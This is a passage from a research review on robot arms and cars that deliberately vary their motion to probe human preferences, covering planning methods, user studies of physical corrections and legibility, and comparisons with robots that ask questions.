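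How much people's effort counts against the probe depends on whether the robot keeps learning afterwards. If the first short run draws no push, the robot keeps taking the short way, and some people will push it later. If the robot ignores those later pushes and each carries a penalty of 0.5, the break-even point rises from 11 runs to 17. With a penalty of 2, the later pushes would outweigh the gain from the better route, and the probe would never be worthwhile. But the later pushes are useful evidence. Most of the remaining loss of 0.17 comes from people who disliked the short way but happened not to push the first time, and nine in ten of them would push on the next run. If the robot keeps learning and plans backwards from the last run, as Bellman's equation requires, the probe is worthwhile with 8 further runs, or 15 if the penalty for a push is 2.

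### Leaving the work to the person

A robot that plans with Bellman's equation can also elicit pushes because they move its arm, which is less welcome than eliciting them for information. A planner that predicts pushes can include that movement in its plan.

Suppose that the person's preference is drawn afresh each morning, with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that a push on the short way moves the arm onto the long way in time to save the run. Probing then has no value as information, because yesterday's push reveals nothing about today's preference. If each push adds a loss of e, the short way has an expected loss of 0.17 + 0.66e, because the person will usually correct the arm when they dislike its route. When e is below about 0.20, this is less than the long way's expected loss of 0.30, so the planner would send the arm the short way every day, and the person would have to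 push it on about two days out of three.

The problem is more serious in the observation model of Losey and colleagues, where the probability of a push depends on the total torque, u_r + u_h. Taken literally, and with no limit on human strength, the model predicts that the person will supply whatever torque the robot doesn't, so the total has the same distribution however much the motors contribute. Only the penalty on human effort, λ‖u_h‖², then makes plans in which the robot moves the arm itself score better than plans that leave the work to the person.

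Losey and colleagues did not leave this trade-off to λ. A full solution to their problem would anticipate the person's actions and plan around them, but they doubted this was desirable in practice: "the robot should not rely on the human to move the robot". They saw QMDP as better in this respect, as well as faster, because the robot plans as if it were alone and uses pushes only to update its belief. This keeps the robot from planning on the person's help, but also from probing for informative corrections.

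A designer can separate the two uses of a push by letting the planner predict what the push will reveal but not what it will do to the arm. Raising λ in a full planner would be a clumsy substitute, because it would also discourage informative pushes. The figure of 11 runs already leaves out the push's effect on the arm, since it counts the full 1.40 against the probe, as if every push came too late to help. If the planner credited the probe with the runs that the person rescues, the probe's cost would be 0.50 instead of 1.73, and it would break even after 2 runs. Leaving out that effect makes the robot probe much less readily, but it also keeps the robot from provoking a push just to have the cup moved.

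## How can a robot plan a probing motion, and has it worked?

The two-route example is small enough to solve by hand, because it has only two objectives, two paths and two responses. A real arm can choose from a continuous range of paths, and its user can respond to each in many ways. Explicit planning methods handle this by adding a bonus for information to the task reward. Implicit methods instead approximate Bellman's equation, so information counts only if it leads to better actions later. Researchers have tested both mainly on simulated cars.

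### A bonus for information

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, planned motions for an autonomous car that had to find out whether another driver was paying attention. The car starts with a candidate sequence of its own controls, u_R, for the next few moments. For each type of driver θ, it predicts the response that would earn that driver the most reward:

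u_H*(θ) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ), over all u_H

This assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance. The car then works out what it would believe after seeing that response. Its observation model is much like the one for pushes. It computes the entropy of the new belief and averages over the types of driver, weighted by their current probabilities. The best plan maximises

E[S(b) − S(b′)] + w × task reward

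Sadigh and colleagues chose the weight w by experiment. A small w makes the car probe more. They kept the task reward in the sum at least for safety, so that the car would still avoid collisions while it probed.

To improve a plan step by step, the car needs to know how the driver's response would change if the plan changed slightly. At the driver's best response, the gradient of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it has to stay zero as u_R varies. Differentiating that condition gives

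∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The mixed derivative at the end measures how much the car's motion changes what the driver would do. It is large for a driver who puts a high weight on avoiding collisions and small for one who doesn't, and the car searches for motions that reveal this difference. The car carries out the start of the best plan and then plans again.

In the three test scenarios, the probing car nudged into the driver's lane on a highway, braked in front of the driver, or inched forward at an intersection. An attentive driver would change speed to stay clear, while a distracted one would carry on. A passive car that only avoided collisions stayed in its lane, kept its speed or waited, so both types of driver behaved much alike around it. Sadigh and colleagues simulated the attentive driver with a reward function fitted to demonstrations, and the distracted one by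 lowering that function's weight on collisions. The probing car had a more accurate belief about the driver's type in every scenario, and the passive car sometimes identified the wrong type.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove the same scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met both cars, sometimes while paying attention and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The probing car estimated a significantly higher probability of attentiveness than the passive car did for attentive drivers, and a significantly lower one for distracted drivers. Averaged over both cars, the estimate was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Sadigh and colleagues show the difference between the two cars only as curves. The probing car also backed off from distracted drivers by returning to its lane or making room at the intersection.

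A robot can learn more about real people, or at least about whether they are looking at the road, by provoking a reaction. The study measured how accurate the car's estimate was, not whether the drive went better. Sadigh and colleagues point out that estimation is not the end goal and that they did not test whether people accept being probed.

### A tree of possible responses

Hu and Fisac argue that a bonus for information is hard to design and its weight hard to tune. Their implicit planner builds a tree of scenarios that starts from the present situation, with each branch representing one sampled combination of what the driver might want and do next. In each branch, the planner updates the belief as the car would if it saw that behaviour. The tree stops branching after a few of these probing steps. In the remaining steps, called exploitation steps, the plan uses what the car has learned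 but doesn't rely on further observations. One of their illustrations has two probing steps and four exploitation steps.

The car can plan different later actions for different branches only if it would have seen different behaviour in them. A probe that makes different drivers react differently lets the car fit its later actions better to each driver, which lowers the average cost.

For this to work, the branches must change when the plan changes. Hu and Fisac approximate the driver's behaviour by a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the car's controls. They draw random samples in advance, then shift and scale them for each plan the solver tries. The solver can therefore find plans that separate the branches, such as driving closer to the other car. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of probing steps, so the tree must be small.

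Hu and Fisac compared this planner with four others in simulated traffic. One was the same kind of planner with a carefully tuned version of the information bonus of Sadigh and colleagues. The other three, which did not probe, were a scenario tree that ignored future observations, a certainty-equivalent planner, and a planner that inferred which of several game-theoretic strategies the human was following. In the main example, the car had to overtake a driver who might be distracted and might prefer either lane. Each version of each planner ran 100 times with different random seeds.

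Both probing planners balanced performance and safety better than the others. The tree planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even in its least cautious version. The planner with the bonus also had few collisions, but consistently did worse on the driving task than the tree planner. In one run, the driver's lane preference changed after six seconds, and all three planners that did not probe collided. The tree planner avoided a collision. It had been approaching along the middle of the road, which revealed more about the driver and left it room to swerve. In another run, the tree planner overtook the driver in six seconds, while the game-theoretic planner was still stuck behind after ten, although the driver was willing to make room.

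The humans in these tests were all simulated, and a collision rate near 15% would be unacceptable beside a person. Planning took 0.48 seconds per step, about the same as with the bonus but longer than the 0.2 seconds each simulated step lasted. The tree covers only the next few seconds, whereas an arm would gain most from learning about the laptop on later mornings, so a designer would have to add a value for what the robot knows when the run ends.

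### Later planners

A robot's default motion can keep it from learning what a person prefers. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who would like to do 25 metres per second but is following an autonomous car doing 20. If the car only observes, it infers that the driver wants to go no faster than it does, and its estimate after 50 seconds was 19.86 metres per second. A car that alternated five seconds of observing with five of probing estimated 23.56. The car is rewarded for changing its belief as much as possible rather than for lowering that belief's entropy, so a motion can score well even if the resulting evidence makes the car less certain. A robot arm that always carries coffee round the table can likewise fail to learn what a person prefers.

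In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) made probing fast enough for crowds. They trained a neural network to predict how people with different personalities walk, so the planner doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every person. The robot samples a set of smooth curves, predicts how everyone would react to each and how those reactions would change its beliefs about their personalities, then picks the curve with the lowest combined cost for progress, collisions and remaining uncertainty. Each planning step took 0.075 seconds with one person and 0.463 seconds with thirty.

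In simulation, probing cut the error in the robot's estimates by 29.2% on average and its uncertainty by 79.9%. Probing helped less when the robot could already learn a lot by watching. With one person walking round a ring-shaped space, the error was 1.67 for the probing robot and 3.46 for the passive one. With a hundred people, the errors were 1.85 and 2.13, because people in a crowd are always reacting to one another and a passive robot can observe those reactions. By analogy, a robot arm has little to gain from probing if its user already corrects it often.

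Ji and colleagues also had 20 people play a computer game in which each steered one figure through a crowd that contained the probing robot. The robot correctly classified 14 of them (70%) as aggressive or shy, as measured by a personality questionnaire. Always guessing "aggressive" would have been right for 11 (55%). Four in five players reported no unacceptable behaviour by any figure in the game, although Ji and colleagues had toned down the robot's behaviour beforehand. The game didn't include a passive robot, so the two robots were compared only through videos of simulated crowds, in which the same 20 people judged the personality of marked figures. They were right 81.5% of the time when the crowd contained the probing robot and 63.9% when it contained the passive one. This suggests that probing makes simulated people's personalities easier to judge, but it doesn't show that probing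 has the same effect with real people.

Probing does not always make driving safer. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, combine an entropy bonus with a term for influencing the other driver and a limit on risk. The limit applies to the average penalty for the worst few per cent of predicted outcomes, so it rules out a probe that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. They ran each of four planners 500 times in each of two scenarios. Their own planner completed 96% of lane merges and 94% of intersection crossings safely. The earlier probing method of Wang and colleagues scored 82% and 78%, worse than a cautious planner that did not probe (87% and 84%). A third probing planner, which also predicted several possible motions for the other driver, reached 92% and 88%.

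The new planner differs from the others in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its probing. The simulated drivers also reacted predictably to probes, which favours any planner that relies on their reactions. Even so, the older method's poor result suggests that adding an information bonus to a robot arm's planner without changing the rest of the planner may work poorly.

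### What driving does not settle

A driver has to react when a car cuts in or risk a crash, but nobody has to push a robot arm, and pushing takes effort. In the study by Sadigh and colleagues, the car was only testing whether drivers were paying attention, so a driver who did not react had effectively shown that they were not. When a user does not push an arm, the reason is less clear. Drivers also give the car evidence continuously, as joystick users do.

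In other respects, probing is easier for a robot arm than for a car. Someone who pushes an arm away from a laptop shows at least roughly which way they want it to move, whereas a driver who brakes shows that they have noticed the car but not where they want it to go. An arm can also probe slowly and with an empty cup, precautions that have no equivalent for a car in traffic.

### A physical test with handovers

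*Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers* (Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, 2018) describes what is probably the closest physical experiment. A robot handed objects to people and tried to learn which arm postures each person found comfortable. It varied which object it offered, its grip and the object's pose, but did not distort its own path. The person responded by choosing where to grasp the object.

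If q is the set of joint angles in the person's arm, the assumed discomfort is

C(q) = (q − q*)ᵀW(q − q*)

where q* is the person's most comfortable posture and W says how much each joint's departure from it matters. The robot assumes that people choose a grasp with probability proportional to exp(−C), compared with the other grasps that the handover allows. The passive robot used the QMDP approximation and offered whatever it expected to be most comfortable. The active robot offered whatever it expected to teach it most.

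In simulations with a two-joint and a seven-joint human arm, each repeated 50 times, the active robot learned faster than the passive one, which was especially bad at learning the joint weights W. With the seven-joint arm, the passive robot's predictions of new grasps became worse than before any learning. The active robot's handovers were less comfortable, and remained so after the passive robot had settled on a decent estimate.

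Five people then did a real handover task with bicycle handlebars and a bicycle lock. The active robot made five handovers, then the passive robot made five, and 16 more handovers tested how well each had learned to predict the person's grip. The active robot offered only the handlebars, whose two grips are far apart, so the person's choice of grip gave information about their posture. The passive robot offered only the lock, which was easy to take from either side. The active robot predicted better after one or two handovers, but after that the two robots predicted almost equally well.

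Despite that head start, four of the five participants said they would choose the passive robot over the active one, although they rated both as equally easy physically. Five people are too few to support firm conclusions, and everyone met the active robot first, so practice may have helped one robot more than the other. Participants also had to respond to the robot, as drivers do, because they couldn't take an object without gripping it somewhere. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would make the effort to correct a robot they could ignore.

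### A procedure for a robot arm

The following procedure for an arm combines published parts. It is a construction and not a tested system.

1. Represent the belief by a set of sampled objectives, each with a probability, as Bestick and colleagues did for postures.

2. Generate candidate paths by bending the current best path. The robot can use the formula with which Losey and colleagues turn a push into a smooth detour, and choose an imaginary push itself. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that already deforms trajectories automatically, though it does so to train a reward model that ranks what the person did above the deformed versions. The robot may not need many candidates. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), two or three directions of movement accounted for at least 96% of the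 squared size of people's corrections in each of three tasks, with a tray, a marker and a cup. The robot can also add the best path for each sampled objective, which acts out a guess about what the person wants.

3. Predict the response to each candidate under each sampled objective. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model gives the probability that the person will push at all, and the path-level observation model gives the likely direction and size of the push. No push is one of the possible responses.

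4. Score each candidate by its expected loss, where o is the person's response, a the path chosen for later runs and n the number of later runs:

   score = E[L(ξ, θ)] + expected effort + n × E_o[min_a E[L(a, θ) | o]]

   The lowest score wins. Here L(ξ, θ) is the loss the path would bring if no push came in time to change it.

5. Discard any path that breaks a limit on force, speed or clearance, including in the places where a push might move the arm. Hu and Fisac describe safety filters that do not depend on any prediction of what the person will do, as well as limits on the probability of an unsafe state. In their own tests they used a weaker method, which penalises unsafe states but does not rule them out. Beside a person, the filter is the better choice, because a probe tests precisely those predictions that the robot is unsure of.

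6. Carry out the best remaining path under impedance control. Then update the probability of each objective, whether or not the person pushed. The likelihoods have to refer to the bent path that the arm actually followed. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* also cautions against treating successive pushes as independent, so it seems safer to count several pushes during one probe as a single response.

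An example with invented numbers shows how the scoring works. A robot carries coffee between a laptop on its left and a stack of letters on its right. It gives equal probability to three kinds of user: one who minds coffee near the laptop, one who minds it near the letters, and one who minds neither. Passing something the user minds carries a penalty of 2 units. A detour around both objects carries a penalty of 0.5 for every user, and nobody pushes the arm during the detour. When the arm passes something they mind, users push it away with probability 0.84. When it passes only things they don't mind, they push it with probability 0.16. If the arm is between the two objects, these unneeded pushes are equally likely to go in either direction. Each push adds a penalty of 0.5 for effort, which the table counts only for the present run.

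| Path on this run | Loss on this run | Information gain | Expected loss on each later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour round both | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Past the laptop only | 0.86 | 0.33 bits | 0.21 |
| Between the two | 1.64 | 0.89 bits | 0.11 |

The path between the two objects is the most informative because the direction of a push shows which object the user minds. The best path depends on how many runs remain. With one later run, the detour has the lowest total loss. With two to seven, the robot should pass only the laptop, and with eight or more it should go between the two objects.

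A planner with a fixed bonus would not make these distinctions. With a bonus of 1 unit per bit of information, it takes the detour, and with 2 units it goes between the objects, however many runs remain. It picks the moderate probe only if the bonus is between about 1.1 and 1.4 units per bit. This is the tuning problem that Hu and Fisac complain about.

The arm can do these calculations before it starts to move, so computing speed matters less than it does for a car. The weakest step is predicting the person's response, since a real user may mistake a deliberately bent path for a fault. If the prediction is wrong, the robot will choose its probes badly and misinterpret the responses.

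### Has anyone tried it with an arm?

Two searches of preprint titles and excerpts in October 2026 found no user study in which a robot arm distorts its path to get people to push it. The searches did not cover the wider literature or the web, so such a study may exist.

The researchers best placed to test robot motion that elicits informative physical corrections have had other aims. Losey and colleagues mention robots that change their paths to avoid physical contact with people, and others that advise their human teachers on how to give better corrections. They chose to develop algorithms that cope with imperfect teachers, and write that "we do not want to optimize the human's corrections". Sadigh and colleagues expected their method to extend to robots that share control with a person, where the robot might deliberately commit to one goal to see whether the user objects. They added that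 researchers would still need to study how people react to this.

The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. The same arm would follow its best path with some users and a bent path with others, and the experimenters would not tell anyone which path to prefer. They would then compare the two groups on how well the arm did the task in later runs and how much users had to push it to reach that performance.

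## How do people correct robots that exaggerate, obscure their goal or err?

A user who sees an arm follow a bent path has to guess why it is bent. If the arm swings wide of the laptop, the user may conclude that it is avoiding the laptop. If it wanders, the user may not know where it is going. If it heads for the wrong place, the user will probably think it has made a mistake. The models of intervention used so far depend mainly on how much value the robot's motion loses, so they predict similar responses to these cases when the loss is the same, but real users may respond differently.

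An experimenter can vary exaggeration and error independently, because exaggeration affects how the arm moves to its final position and error affects what that position is.

### What exaggeration does

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which helps an observer who does not yet know the robot's goal to infer it, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Predictable motion usually follows a short, efficient path. Experiments in the paper supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict.

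Their model assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. Suppose the arm started at S and has reached x. The probability that it is heading for a goal G is then

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − C(x→G)) / exp(−C(S→G))

C is the cost of a path, for instance its length, and the arrows stand for the best path between two points. A goal is likely if passing through x adds little to the cost of reaching it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the motion, giving more weight to the early part.

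Suppose an arm is about to put a cup on one of two coasters, both a metre ahead, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. Let the cost be path length in units of 10 cm, and let the observer start with even odds. If the arm heads straight for the right-hand coaster, the observer gives that coaster a probability of 0.82 by the time the arm is half a metre ahead. If the arm bows outwards, so that it is 40 cm to the right at that point, the probability is 0.97. The bowed path is only 10% longer. A user who wanted the cup on the left could therefore push sooner, while much of the path could still be changed.

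Exaggeration can make a robot's intent clearer, but too much confuses people. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a path could stray from what an observer would expect. Novice users found the motion more legible within that limit, but beyond it they found the path confusing and were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent. Moderate exaggeration does not seem to put people off. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical collaboration task, and the results suggest that both kinds of motion improved performance, trust and comfort.

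### Sixty people supervising an arm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied how exaggeration and error affect physical corrections. A seven-joint arm picked up coloured shapes and tried to put each one in the hole of the same colour. Sixty participants each supervised 64 placements and were told to interrupt and guide the arm whenever and however they saw fit. The arm let participants move it by hand, then continued to the nearest target when they let go.

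The robot was either poor or good at the task. Without corrections, the poor robot would have succeeded in 25% of placements and the good one in 75%. In half of the intended failures, the arm was heading for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half for a spot near the right hole.

The robot's paths were predictable, legible or illegible. On an illegible path, the robot first moved towards goals it did not plan to visit. Ten people saw each of the six combinations of competence and path, and each person saw only one combination.

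The experimenters told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if more placements succeeded. In fact the robot followed preset paths throughout, and everyone received the maximum payment.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the good robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They expected people to distrust the poor robot and correct it when it was about to succeed. They also expected legible motion to help people correct the robot earlier and judge more accurately which placements would fail.

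### When people stepped in

People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, contrary to the prediction. The first correction came after an average of 13.6 seconds for the good robot and 14.8 for the poor one when the motion was legible, and after 13.5 and 14.3 seconds when it was predictable. These gaps are small, but they came near the end of the movement. With legible motion, the good robot had 16% of its path left when people stepped in, compared with 4% for the poor robot. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. Wang and colleagues report no such difference for illegible motion.

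They suggest that people expect a lot of a robot that usually succeeds, so they step in at any sign of trouble, but give a poor robot the "benefit of the doubt" until it is clearly about to fail. That is plausible, but the statistical tests treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent. If a few people who supervised the good robot habitually grabbed it early, they could account for much of the difference.

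The study found no evidence that legible motion brought earlier corrections or helped people judge which placements would fail. With ten people per combination, it could have missed a modest effect. The task also left little room for legibility to help, because in half of the failures the arm was heading close to the right hole, and an exaggerated path towards a near miss looks much like one towards the hole itself. Some of the legible paths may also have been confusing, because Wang and colleagues optimised the legibility of each path until it stopped improving and describe no limit like the one Dragan and Srinivasa found necessary.

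Later work from the same laboratory also gives little sign that legibility affects when people intervene. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues removed one feature of the motion at a time from their model of when people step in. Predictions got worse when they removed the measure of efficiency or the measure of how directly the arm was heading for the goal. They mention no such loss for legibility. Corrections much before the last third of the path were too rare to analyse, at 6.5% of the data. An exaggerated path is less direct than a straight one, so a user might push the arm for that reason even if they understand where it is going.

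### Which mistakes people corrected

According to the published results, people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's intended failures and 2.8% of the good robot's. They made unnecessary corrections to 2.0% of the poor robot's intended successes and 9.8% of the good robot's. Both differences were statistically significant and the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. If the figures are right, a robot that often fails gets a smaller share of the corrections it needs.

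However, these rates conflict with others in the same paper. Wang and colleagues also report that intended failures made up 4.1% of the placements people left alone with the poor robot and 7.1% with the good one. Each person supervising the poor robot saw 48 intended failures and 16 intended successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about five alone. They can have left at most 16 successes alone, so failures should make up about a quarter of the placements they left alone, not 4.1%. Even if a few people made nearly all the misses, the average share could not be below 8%.

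The figures are consistent if the labels on these two measures were swapped. If people missed 4.1% of the 48 failures, they left about two alone, which is about 11% of all the placements they would then have left alone. The good robot's figures are also consistent if the labels were swapped.

The rates of unnecessary correction may have a similar problem. According to the appendix, people corrected the poor robot 1,411 times and the good one 539 times. If the labels were swapped, about 1,381 and 446 of these corrections followed failures. That leaves about 30 corrected successes for the poor robot and 93 for the good one, or about 6% of the intended successes in each case.

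| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct, as published | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| The same, if the labels were swapped | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Successes that people corrected, as published | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| The same, worked out from the counts | about 6% | about 6% |

Only the raw data could confirm this reconstruction. If it is right, people missed somewhat more of the good robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. The difference was also short-lived, since without the first eight placements the rates were 3.1% for the poor robot and 4.0% for the good one, and the gap was no longer significant. The published finding would then mostly reflect how often each robot failed, because when a robot fails more often, more of the placements that people leave alone will be failures.

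Even at face value, the published rates don't imply that people's responses to a poor robot are less informative overall. Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to its planned placement being wrong. At the published rates, seeing whether the person steps in yields 0.67 bits of information for both the poor robot and the good one. A correction is more reliable evidence with the poor robot, because it means a 98% chance that the placement was wrong, compared with 91% for the good robot. If nobody steps in, the chance that the placement was wrong is 10% for the poor robot and 3% for the good one.

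### Effort and precision

Methods that learn from corrections often assume that more precise corrections take more effort, so people trade one against the other. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the torque people applied during a correction, and precision by how close the gripper ended to the right position and angle. With the poor robot, the correlation between effort and precision was 0.18 for predictable motion, 0.17 for illegible motion and 0.01 for legible motion. They conclude that effort is a weaker indicator of precision when a poor robot moves legibly, and suggest that such a robot should move predictably.

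The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is only 0.18, and the correlations with the good robot, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, are all indistinguishable from zero. The difference between legible and predictable motion has a p-value of 0.0075, but it is one of eleven comparisons in the appendix, and correcting for all eleven raises it to about 0.08. Designers of a robot that probes by exaggerating should not assume that a hard push is a careful one, but that seems equally true for a robot that doesn't exaggerate.

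### Errors, trust and the wish to teach

A probing robot may look as if it is making mistakes, and people who have taught a robot may not forgive these easily. In *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues hypothesised that people might ignore small mistakes by a robot they had taught. In *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, Aliasghari (2021) describes an experiment in which 139 participants experienced teaching trainee robots. Larger errors damaged trust more, but even a small one could damage it significantly. The size of the effect was related to the participant's personality. Participants' views of the robots improved as the robots got better at the task.

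Someone who distrusts a robot might watch it more closely, so less trust does not necessarily mean fewer corrections. How much feedback reveals about an error depends on how people give it. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) points out that, with some interfaces, errors of very different severity may draw the same feedback. A push can vary in force and direction, so it could show how severe the error was.

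*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) argues from theories of human learning that teachers often expect a learner's behaviour to change during the lesson. It reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots, without claiming to cover the whole field. In some of these studies, scripted movements and gaze were enough to make people think a robot was learning. People exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing even though the robot wasn't learning.

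The arm that Wang and colleagues used was scripted too. People who supervised the poor robot were told that it was learning, but it never improved, and they corrected it an average of 47 times in 64 placements. Those who supervised the good robot corrected it only 18 times on average. Some people with the poor robot may have waited longer to correct it because teaching it seemed pointless, or because they were tired. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a robot's errors from the effects of its failure to learn and of the extra work.

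A probing robot that learns would make a different impression if its user could see the change. Dallas and colleagues note that a teacher may recognise learning only when the robot's behaviour changes enough to observe. If an arm provokes a push near the laptop and then shifts its next path by a centimetre, the user may conclude that it ignored the push.

A robot can also prompt better teaching without making a mistake. Dallas and colleagues describe a study in which a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. People who taught this robot placed more importance on giving varied examples than people whose robot stayed still did, and the robot's performance improved. Moving between demonstrations resembles Losey and O'Malley's idea of choosing an informative start position, although the participants gave demonstrations instead of corrections.

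How people respond also depends on their experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), supervisors redirected a robot by placing waypoints. Novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert users waited until the robot met an obstacle. The robot's situation affected the timing more than expertise did. An experienced user might therefore not correct a mild probe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

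### Should a robot make mistakes on purpose?

Wang and colleagues recommend that a highly competent robot avoid deviating from its best behaviour, because people react to small signs of error, and say that a robot that makes mistakes anyway can explore more. But this sensitivity is useful when the robot is meant to elicit corrections. A very small deliberate deviation can fail because users tolerate it, and they may tolerate less from a robot they expect to do well. A good robot might therefore get a useful push from a smaller deviation than a poor one would need.

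The robot might lose this advantage if it probed often, because users could come to expect less of it. The study does not show how quickly that would happen, since each participant saw only one level of competence. The good robot in the study also failed a quarter of the time, so we can't tell how people would treat a household arm that had worked well for months and then strayed once.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that designers consider having a robot occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes, which might reduce the work people put into unnecessary corrections. They did not test this, and their own figures give little support for it. At the published rate, each person who supervised the good robot made fewer than five unnecessary corrections in 64 placements. If people corrected every deliberate mistake, five such mistakes would add more corrections than the policy could prevent.

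The proposal also conflicts with their view that missed corrections do more harm than unnecessary ones, because a robot can take an uncorrected failure for correct behaviour. In their published figures, people left more of the robot's failures uncorrected when it was the robot that failed more often. A deliberate mistake could still be worthwhile, but for what the robot learns from the response.

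Given this evidence, a robot arm would do better to probe by varying its route than by varying its result. It could swing wide of the laptop, though not so wide that users can't interpret the motion, and still put the cup where it belongs. It should probe rarely and visibly change its path after a push. If frequent probing makes an arm look incompetent, people may correct it less often, but the contradictory error rates leave that uncertain. The timing results suggest that people may also correct it later. In the experiment, they typically let the poorly performing robot cover about 95% of its path before they stepped in. By then, an arm carrying coffee would have crossed the table, and the push would mostly show where the user wants the cup put down.

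## What does probing cost the person, and would asking cost less?

To push a robot's arm away from a laptop, a user has to be watching the arm, notice that something is wrong and stop what they were doing. The push takes physical effort and puts a hand near moving machinery. A user who made the same correction yesterday may feel that the robot ignored them, and may get irritated if this keeps happening. The calculations so far represent all of this with a single term for effort.

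Of the burdens that probing places on people, researchers have measured physical effort best. Losey and colleagues recorded the force and time people spent on corrections, and Wang and colleagues recorded torque, but neither study separated the corrections the robot provoked from those people would have made anyway. There is less evidence about irritation, which Sadigh and colleagues left to later work. Two later studies offer limited and conflicting evidence. Most people in Bestick and colleagues' handover test preferred the passive robot, while most players in Ji and colleagues' crowd game saw nothing unacceptable, and nobody pushed a robot arm in either study. Contact risk and the sense of being ignored seem to be the least studied burdens.

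### Robots that ask questions

Robots that ask questions also take up people's attention, and there is better evidence on how people respond to them. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught Simon, a robot with a humanoid upper body, to recognise figures made of two paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. Each person taught four such concepts. In one session Simon asked nothing. In the others it asked questions after every example, only when examples were becoming uninformative, or only when the teacher invited them. Each question was a request to swap one shape for another, which teachers could ignore.

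Each shape in the task has a colour, a form and a size, so six features might matter. Once the teacher has shown one correct figure, 64 rules are still possible, because each feature either matters or doesn't. If Simon then changes one feature at a time, every answer halves the number of possible rules, and six questions are enough. Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples in all three sessions with questions. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference between those three, so asking constantly brought no clear benefit over asking occasionally.

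Questions didn't save the teachers time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. But they enjoyed teaching more when Simon asked questions, and thought it more intelligent. People disagreed about constant questions. One participant found that session "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or sidelined. Given a choice between the two versions that limited questions, two thirds preferred the one that let them invite the questions themselves. With 24 people, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Everyone also taught the silent robot first, and taught a different concept to each version, so practice and easier concepts may explain some of the improvement.

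A robot arm could copy the version that people liked best by probing only when its user switches on a teaching mode. The user would then choose when to be interrupted, but might never switch the mode on. Some of Simon's teachers forgot to invite questions, so the robot learned passively.

People were also good at spotting uninformative questions. Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes had to ask an uninformative question before it could ask a useful one. Some teachers tested Simon on the figure it had requested and found that it could already answer correctly. When Simon asked only under certain conditions, most of the questions that people declined were uninformative. Cakmak and colleagues suspect that such questions made teachers less willing to answer the useful ones. An arm that moves back towards the laptop after its user has corrected it there runs the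 same risk, and this repetition is probably what would make the user feel ignored.

People would probably tolerate probes less well than Simon's questions. Simon's teachers had come to teach, but someone working beside a robot arm wants to get on with their own work. Ignoring a probe is also riskier, because the user may end up with coffee near their laptop, while a teacher lost nothing by ignoring Simon.

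Later studies have tried to make robots' questions less tiring. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that a robot that always asks what it is least sure about makes the teacher's job hard, which can cause delays or more mistakes. They compared that strategy with one that kept the questions flowing naturally, and with a mixture of the two. In a study with 26 people and a small humanoid robot, the mixture was a good compromise between learning and workload.

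Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, address the same problem for robots that request demonstrations. Their robot starts with situations close to the end of the task and works backwards to harder ones, so each request resembles the last. In a study with 26 people, this took significantly less of the teachers' time and led to fewer failed attempts than another method in which the robot chose its requests. People also taught better afterwards, even in situations they had not seen. This suggests that an arm should finish learning about the laptop before it probes near the table, even if it is slightly more uncertain about the table.

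### Choosing between two paths

A robot can also carry out two paths and ask which the person prefers. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey combine such choices with corrections and demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot trains three neural networks to score paths, so it needs no list of features. People can give any of the three kinds of feedback unprompted. The robot can also ask for preferences, but it never moves in order to attract a correction.

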